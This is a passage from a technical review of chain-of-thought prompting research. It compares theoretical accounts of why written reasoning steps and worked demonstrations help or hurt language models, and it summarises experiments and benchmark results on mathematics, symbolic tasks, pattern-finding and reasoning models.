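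The theorems also don't establish whether training would find the parameters that make these computations possible. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks, with a million examples of each: the two mathematical ones, finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and computing the edit distance between two strings. Three-layer models that wrote out intermediate steps were almost perfect on every task, including systems of five equations whose solutions took about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60% accuracy, even with up to five layers.

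The models that wrote steps also performed well with imperfect training data. On arithmetic, accuracy stayed above 95% when 30% of the training solutions lacked a step and contained a wrong token. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on ones with 16 to 18.

These results agree with the theorems but do not show that the direct models lacked depth. The main arithmetic tests had only four to six operations per expression, and the equations had three to five variables. The direct models also received much less information in training, because the researchers had removed every intermediate value from the models' data.

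Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a third kind of training, called "hint". In the cup problem, a hint model learns to predict the current row at each shuffle, so it sees the same intermediate rows as a model trained on chains, but it can't read its own predictions back. On long lists of shuffles, the models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five cups, while models that wrote the rows did well. On addition that wraps around at 7, where the order doesn't matter, shallow hint models did well on lists of moderate length, though written steps still helped on longer ones.

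This is good evidence that the extra labels alone don't explain the benefit. It doesn't fully rule out easier training, because the two kinds of model had to learn different things. To predict the row after 50 shuffles, the chain model had to learn how one shuffle changes the previous row, while the hint model had to learn to combine all 50 shuffles.

### Why full chains are easier to learn from

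The training account starts from this difference. Suppose the shuffles have ten arbitrary names and the learner doesn't know what any of them means. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so each name could stand for any of 120 shuffles. A chain that shows the row before and after each shuffle reveals what each name in it means, so one chain with all ten names is enough to learn them all.

A learner that sees only final rows needs at least ten examples, since each answer can cut the possibilities by a factor of at most 120 on average. Finding the solution may be harder than collecting the examples, because there are 120¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁰, ways to assign shuffles to names, too many to try one by one.

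Joshi and colleagues (2025) study how many examples and how much computation learning requires in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. Their learner has to find a single rule that produces each next token, then apply it repeatedly. Each step in a full chain is a separate example of the rule, while an answer shows only the result of applying it many times. For some simple rules, such as comparing a weighted sum of earlier tokens with a threshold, they show that learning is computationally feasible from chains but hard from answers alone, under standard assumptions. Hanneke and colleagues' results on the number of examples, covered earlier, belong to the same line of work.

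Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure the benefit with a quantity they call *CoT information*. Consider every rule that gives wrong answers on at least a share ε of questions. For each one, find the probability A that it matches the true rule on both the steps and the answer to a random question. The CoT information is the smallest value of −log A among these rules. The number of training examples needed is then roughly

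d / (CoT information)

where d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. With answers alone, the usual requirement is about d/ε.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules, and every wrong one gives the right answer to 90% of questions but the right steps and answer to only 10%. A wrong rule survives n examples with probability 0.9ⁿ if the learner sees only answers, and 0.1ⁿ if it sees full chains. To keep the total chance of any wrong rule surviving below 5%, the learner needs 94 examples with only answers or 5 with full chains.

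This closely resembles the separation λ of Hu and colleagues. When the rules involve no randomness and the questions come from the same distribution, the overlap between two rules' examples is the probability that they agree. The squared Hellinger distance is then 1 − A, and if both measures cover the same set of wrong rules,

CoT information = −log(1 − λ)

In the example, λ is 0.1 for answers and 0.9 for chains, and the CoT information is 0.105 and 2.3.

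The two theories use similar mathematics to describe different processes. In Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty's theory, the examples change the learner's parameters, whereas in Hu and colleagues' theory, examples in the prompt help a fixed model choose among tasks it has already learned. High CoT information therefore doesn't explain why eight demonstrations helped GPT-3, although it may help explain how GPT-3 learned to write useful steps.

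### Predictions that tell the accounts apart

The accounts' predictions differ most clearly when an experiment changes one part of the usual procedure. The table gives each account's prediction if it were the whole explanation.

| Change | Task inference | More computation | Easier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless filler before the answer | No gain | Gain on parallel work only | No gain unless training taught the model to use it |
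| Correct steps for the new question supplied by someone else | No gain once the task is clear | As much gain as from the model's own correct steps | Gain if the remaining step is familiar |
| More layers, direct answer | No gain if inference is already good | Gain | Little gain from layers alone |
| More worked demonstrations, direct answer | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Written steps, no demonstrations | No gain | Gain | Gain if training included similar chains |

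Filler such as a row of dots gives the model more positions at which to work, but it carries no results back to the bottom layer, so the longest sequence of dependent operations is no longer than before. Dots should therefore help with many independent checks but not with a long list of shuffles. Li and colleagues use this to explain why replacing the steps with dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

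In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested the case in which dots should help. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 items has 220 triples, and a model can check each one without waiting for the others. Small transformers solved this task only with dots. They learned to use the dots only with specific, detailed supervision, so ordinary training text probably doesn't teach this skill easily.

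Larger models now seem able to make some use of extra tokens that contain no reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition math problems without written reasoning. Adding filler, such as a sequence of numbers, raised accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem had a similar effect. Neither addition contains new information about the task, so task inference does not easily explain the gain. The gain is also small, which suggests that extra parallel computation is not the main benefit of written steps.

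There is less evidence on steps supplied by someone else. Li and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave the model the correct chain so far and checked its prediction of each next token. A model that gets every token right this way would also write the whole chain correctly by itself. High scores therefore show that the steps are enough for the model to continue, but not whether a person's steps help more or less than the model's own.

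Adding layers usually helped Feng and colleagues' models that answer directly, though accuracy still dropped sharply on longer inputs. This favours the computational account, as does Yao and colleagues' finding that questions with more hops need more layers. However, extra depth does not explain why their models also needed far more training data. Looped models gain depth by reusing their layers, but if the number of loops is fixed, the theorems about fixed depth still apply.

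The earlier experiment by Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues is the clearest test of whether worked demonstrations help when the model does not write out the steps itself. Given such demonstrations, their 12-layer GPT-2 could answer directly, while the 6-layer one also had to write the intermediate values. Neither task inference nor extra computation alone explains both results.

The main evidence that written steps help without demonstrations is the gain Kojima and colleagues got from an instruction alone. Better task inference can explain little of that gain. The result doesn't favour computation over training as the explanation, because the model's training text probably included many worked solutions.

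### Where the accounts compete

The explanations are compatible if they describe different stages. Training teaches a model the individual steps, demonstrations show it which task to perform, and writing out the steps lets it use each result in the next step. All three could contribute to the same correct answer on GSM8K.

The two explanations disagree about why a particular direct answer fails, and they suggest different remedies. If the network has too few layers, no amount of training on the same architecture will help, but if training is the limit, the same network should succeed with better data or a better objective. In Shi's experiment on two-hop questions, changing the training loss more than doubled direct accuracy without adding a layer, so the models already had enough depth for many of the questions they had been getting wrong. The locality theory can also explain failures on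 questions that need only two lookups. But if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, better training can't make a network of fixed depth and polynomial width give correct direct answers for ever longer lists of shuffles.

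## Which tasks and models benefit in practice

Written steps help a great deal with mathematics and formal logic, and much less with most other tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found this pattern in published results and in their own tests.

### Gains by type of task

For the survey, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. Where a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best one for each method. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, including commonsense, reading comprehension and translation, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without it.

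Published comparisons may not be representative, because researchers tend to pick tasks where they expect a method to work. The new tests, on 14 models and 20 datasets, produced results similar to those of the published comparisons. The prompts in these tests contained no demonstrations and asked for either an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning.

| Type of question | Direct | With steps | Gain in points |
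|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (such as murder mysteries) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The gain in mathematics also depended on the model. Llama 2 7B, the weakest, rose from 9.3% without steps to 17.2% with them, while Qwen 2 7B, a newer model of the same size, rose from 15.9% to 53.5%. As in the 2022 experiments, writing out steps helps only if the model can carry them out. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that the paper counts as mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B scored 23.2% with steps and 25.9% without, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

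Outside the mathematical and symbolic categories, intermediate steps produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 comparisons. Twenty-six of these were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two collections of exam questions in many subjects. As much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

An equals sign is a convenient marker of calculation, but it is less useful for deciding in advance whether to ask for steps, because it may appear only in the model's reply.

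### Planning and calculating

Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of a solution the steps improve. In one GSM8K problem, one person says there were 48 people and another says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40.

In one experiment, models first wrote a plan for solving each question, as a short Python program or, for logic questions, as formulas. The model then either answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to software that executed it. On many datasets, having the plan accounted for only a small part of the gain over direct answering. Working through it in writing helped much more, especially in mathematics, and using the software worked better still in most settings.

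This is more direct evidence for the computational account than the benchmark averages are. Once the program is given, there is little doubt about the task, yet the model still benefits from writing out the calculation. Easier training could still explain the benefit, since training text may contain many worked calculations and few programs followed immediately by their results.

### Reasoning switched on and off

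Many recent models can answer with or without long reasoning first, which lets researchers compare both modes on the same model. *OptimalThinkingBench*, a 2025 benchmark that *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises, includes 72 domains where reasoning helps little or not at all. Reasoning generally helps with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, a list close to the one from 2024.

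Some newer results don't fit that division. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tested models on classifying the sentiment of texts, which involves no calculation. Reasoning improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons on GoEmotions, a dataset with fine-grained emotion labels, but had mixed effects on Amazon reviews. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, which are symbolic. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes, and it made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks where the model's accuracy was already nearly perfect. The same was true of the largest PaLM on one-step word problems in 2022.

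Results are mixed on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character knows or believes. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models clearly outperformed non-reasoning models from the same series on one benchmark but did worse in every pairing on another. The models were trained separately, so these differences may reflect their training as well as the reasoning.

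### When steps interfere with finding a pattern

The strongest evidence in favour of direct answering comes from tasks where the model must infer a rule from examples. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine such datasets. In one problem, the list [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22] and [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73], because the rule is to keep whatever follows the first 0. Other datasets use grids of symbols or invented languages. Every prompt contained answer-only demonstrations and asked the model either to answer without explanation or to reason first.

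Direct answering beat chain-of-thought by 5.1 points on average, a relative improvement of 20.4%. These figures imply average accuracies of about 30% for direct answering and 25% for chain-of-thought. The relative advantage was 41.9% on symbolic datasets and 10.4% on textual ones. On two datasets, Zheng and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15, and the gap widened.

Here, unlike in GSM8K, the steps mostly concern the task θ, because the model is trying to state the rule. A direct answer can draw on every rule that is still plausible, whereas a written solution usually commits to one. As with the chains in the earlier example, the most probable single rule can give *a* while the others together favour *b*. Zheng and colleagues always used greedy decoding. An ideal Bayesian model that gives its most probable answer would do at least as well directly as after committing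 to one rule, so Bayesian averaging correctly predicts the direction of the gap. It doesn't explain why the gap widened, because with enough demonstrations the posterior concentrates on one rule and the two methods should converge.

Zheng and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first part is distance, since reasoning puts hundreds of tokens between the demonstrations and the answer. To test this, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from numbers as high as 400 before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. They also placed a model's written reasoning before the demonstrations and asked for a direct answer. This worked much better than ordinary CoT, though not as well as direct answering with no reasoning.

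Distance can't fully explain the harm, because on two datasets the recitations did less harm than real reasoning even when they were longer. The second reason is that models are bad at stating rules. Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could infer a rule from the demonstrations and whether they could apply the correct rule when given it, and models were consistently worse at inferring the rule.

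Yet models often answered correctly even after writing a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, which uses an invented language, models both inferred and applied the rule correctly on 5.3% of questions, but their CoT answers were right on 16.7%. In the task with lists, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a function that would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40] and then gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93]. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an implicit process, similar to direct answering, operates alongside the written reasoning and produces many of the correct answers. On GSM8K, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that correct answers nearly always followed sound steps. Treating the written chain as the hidden variable z, on which the answer depends, therefore fits some tasks much better than others.

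Early reasoning models did not remove the problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% while using about 13 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, which averaged 26.5% answering directly. R1 did better than V3 on a set of abstract puzzles and worse at translating sentences into formal notation. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at proposing several rules and checking them.

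### What worked demonstrations still add

All these comparisons concern steps that the model writes, rather than worked demonstrations that it is shown. Strong models mostly do not need such demonstrations for standard mathematics.

Sprague and colleagues repeated many of their tests with demonstrations in the prompt. Intermediate steps helped on nearly the same datasets as before and by similar amounts, although the size of the gain changed on some symbolic tasks.

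*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* isolates the effect of demonstrations more cleanly, because every prompt told the model to reason step by step. The researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight worked demonstrations, but for strong models most of these did no better than using no demonstrations. When they varied the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models, the rare improvements on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, and nearly every setting on the harder MATH benchmark did worse than no demonstrations. Older and weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still benefited significantly from demonstrations. Solutions written by stronger models made better demonstrations, but only occasionally beat using none.

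The paper's error analysis suggests that it oversimplifies when it concludes that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 were on the same questions. The demonstrations therefore turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones. Almost any change to a prompt will alter some answers, so this doesn't prove that the model learned from the demonstrations, but it clearly did not ignore them.

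Even in 2022, demonstrations helped partly by showing the model what form the answer should take. Kojima and colleagues gave a model worked commonsense questions as demonstrations for arithmetic. These helped substantially when both tasks were multiple choice, and much less when the arithmetic answers were numbers. In both cases, the model did better with no demonstrations and an instruction to think step by step.

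### Demonstrations for reasoning models

Demonstrations can hurt the performance of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek and OpenAI both advised against worked demonstrations for their early reasoning models, and *From Harm to Help* tested whether better demonstrations would avoid the problem. For each question, the researchers chose the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000, with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They tested five open models, three from the Qwen3 series and two trained on R1's reasoning.

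On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by about 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On difficult science questions, the drops were 1% to 5% with one demonstration and 4% to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so individual results on it are noisy, but every model got worse on both benchmarks.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 generally improved as the number of worked demonstrations increased to as many as 128. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens. Models without reasoning training were unstable, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes lost accuracy with more demonstrations.

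The choice of demonstrations probably explains part of the disagreement. Chung and colleagues found that picking the most similar questions helped models classify customers' banking queries but hurt on all three reasoning tasks, where even the least similar questions worked better. *From Harm to Help* used similar questions throughout, and problems with similar wording can need different methods. The two studies also differ in problem difficulty and demonstration length. Also, an improvement from 16 to 128 demonstrations doesn't show that 128 are better than none.

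Chung and colleagues also switched off the long reasoning while keeping all 128 demonstrations. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.8% on geometry and from 91.3% to 88.2% on number theory, but stayed at 72.7% on questions about detective stories. The format still called for a worked solution before the answer, so this compares long reasoning with shorter steps, not with direct answering.

The harmful demonstrations did contain useful information. *From Harm to Help* describes a procedure in which the model compares the demonstration with the new question, extracts general advice, and then solves the question without seeing the original solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% to 48% on AIME 2025. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation, but the procedure also outperformed other methods that use more computation on each question.

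### Do vanishing gains refute task inference?

Demonstrations can remove only the doubt left by the rest of the prompt, including the instruction, which also counts as evidence in the analysis by Tong and colleagues. The task is clear from a GSM8K problem but not from a list of numbers. Suppose a clear question and instruction already put 99% of the posterior on the true task, and the other tasks give wrong answers. Perfect demonstrations could then reduce the divergence by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01. If the question left 60% of the posterior on wrong tasks, they could reduce it by −log 0.4, or about 0.92.

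So the theory predicts small gains from demonstrations on GSM8K, but also that strong models will still need them when the question does not reveal the task. A recent test supports the second prediction. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the prompt presented a network of fruit names through a random walk, and the model had to name the item two steps to the right. The instruction was only to complete the pattern and reply with one item. GPT-6.1-Terra, with reasoning off, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, and demonstrations also helped Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus.

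The theory has more trouble explaining why demonstrations helped Llama 2 7B on GSM8K but not the newer Qwen2.5, since the questions state the task equally clearly for both. In the ideal version of the theory, the gain depends on the tasks and the training data, not separately on the model's ability. One possible explanation is that newer models have trained on far more step-by-step solutions, which gives that way of answering a high prior. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* suggests a similar cause. This explanation is reasonable, but it was offered only after the result was known.

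Harm from demonstrations is harder for the theory to explain, since correct information never makes an ideal Bayesian model worse on average. The choice of similar questions can explain part of the harm, because the theory assumes that the demonstrations and the new question are independent draws. In ordinary text, two nearly identical questions often do have the same answer, and a model that copies may be following that regularity. This does not explain the effect of order. When Chung and colleagues shuffled the same demonstrations five times, accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more as the number of demonstrations grew. Hu and colleagues' general model allows order to matter, but it does not predict that the effect grows with the number of demonstrations.

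### How each account fits the results

The table compares the four accounts with the benchmark results. A prediction counts as made beforehand only if it could be derived from the theory without knowing the result.

| Account | Implied beforehand | Fits only afterwards | Gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task inference | Demonstrations help when the question leaves the task unclear | Older models gain from demonstrations on GSM8K and newer ones do not | Harm from correct demonstrations; gains from steps without any demonstrations |
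| Locality | Steps help to connect facts that rarely appear together | Large gains in arithmetic | Losses on pattern-finding tasks |
| Shared rules | Worked demonstrations help most when every step follows the same rule | The uneven gains across types of task | Large gains on problems with varied steps |
| Extra computation | Steps help when many operations depend on one another | Little gain on commonsense and knowledge | Losses on pattern-finding tasks; differences between models of similar size |

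**Extra computation** is the explanation that best fits the evidence on written steps. Its main theorems appeared in 2023 and early 2024, before the survey by Sprague and colleagues. The researchers who proved them already knew that steps help with mathematics, so the large gains there are a weak test of the theory. The experiment that separated planning from calculating is a better test, and its results were what the theory would suggest. But the theorems don't identify which benchmark questions are too long for a given model. They also show what steps make possible, so they do little to explain why steps sometimes make answers worse.

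**Locality** gets some support from a comparison of two datasets, though the comparison was not designed as a test. StrategyQA contains questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require facts seldom found in the same document. Steps significantly helped 10 of the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested on it. MuSiQue questions also require several facts, but the dataset supplies passages that contain them, and the 14 models averaged 62.4% with steps and 63.5% without. This is roughly what one would expect if steps mainly help to connect separately learned facts, although the two datasets differ in other ways. The account extends easily to arithmetic, since small sums are common in training text and whole word problems with their answers are not. But nearly any multi-step question would fit the account unless someone checks what the training text contains.

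The **shared rules** explanation has the least support from broad benchmarks. Wang, Dong and Lei published their theory after the survey and cite the uneven gains it reports as motivation, so the theory did not predict them. GSM8K problems mix addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, yet steps raised accuracy on them by as much as 66.9 points. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which allow gains when the rules differ and apply to prompts with worked demonstrations, which those prompts lacked. But it does suggest that repeating a rule isn't the main factor in whether steps help. A proper test would sort benchmark questions by whether their steps repeat the same operation, then compare how much worked demonstrations improve accuracy in each group.

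Task inference explains the effect of demonstrations well but explains little about why written steps help. This matches the evidence from strong models on mathematics, where written steps still matter after demonstrations have stopped helping.

### Quantities that nobody has measured on benchmarks

These comparisons rest on a loose resemblance between benchmark questions and the tasks in the theories. None of the benchmark studies above estimates the separation λ, the distribution shift κ, or L, which measures how sharply the loss changes. Wang, Dong and Lei used artificial tasks because a pretrained model's existing knowledge makes real benchmarks hard to interpret. They leave measuring their own quantities on complex tasks to future work.

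There are some partial substitutes. Zheng and colleagues measured how often models could state the rule behind the demonstrations, which is related to how well the demonstrations identify the task, but models sometimes used rules they could not state. The vector similarities in *The Signal is in the Steps* roughly measure locality.

A researcher with an open model should be able to estimate λ roughly by describing the true task and a wrong task in words, then calculating the probability the model gives each demonstration under each description. As in the derivation of the error bound, the square root of the likelihood ratio, averaged over demonstrations of the true task, estimates one minus the squared Hellinger distance. If answer-only demonstrations were typically 4 times less probable under the wrong description and worked ones 100 times less probable, the separations would be about 0.5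 and 0.9. The result would depend on which wrong tasks the researcher included and how well the model's probabilities reflect the true ones. Even so, repeating this over many datasets would show whether worked demonstrations help most where they increase λ most.
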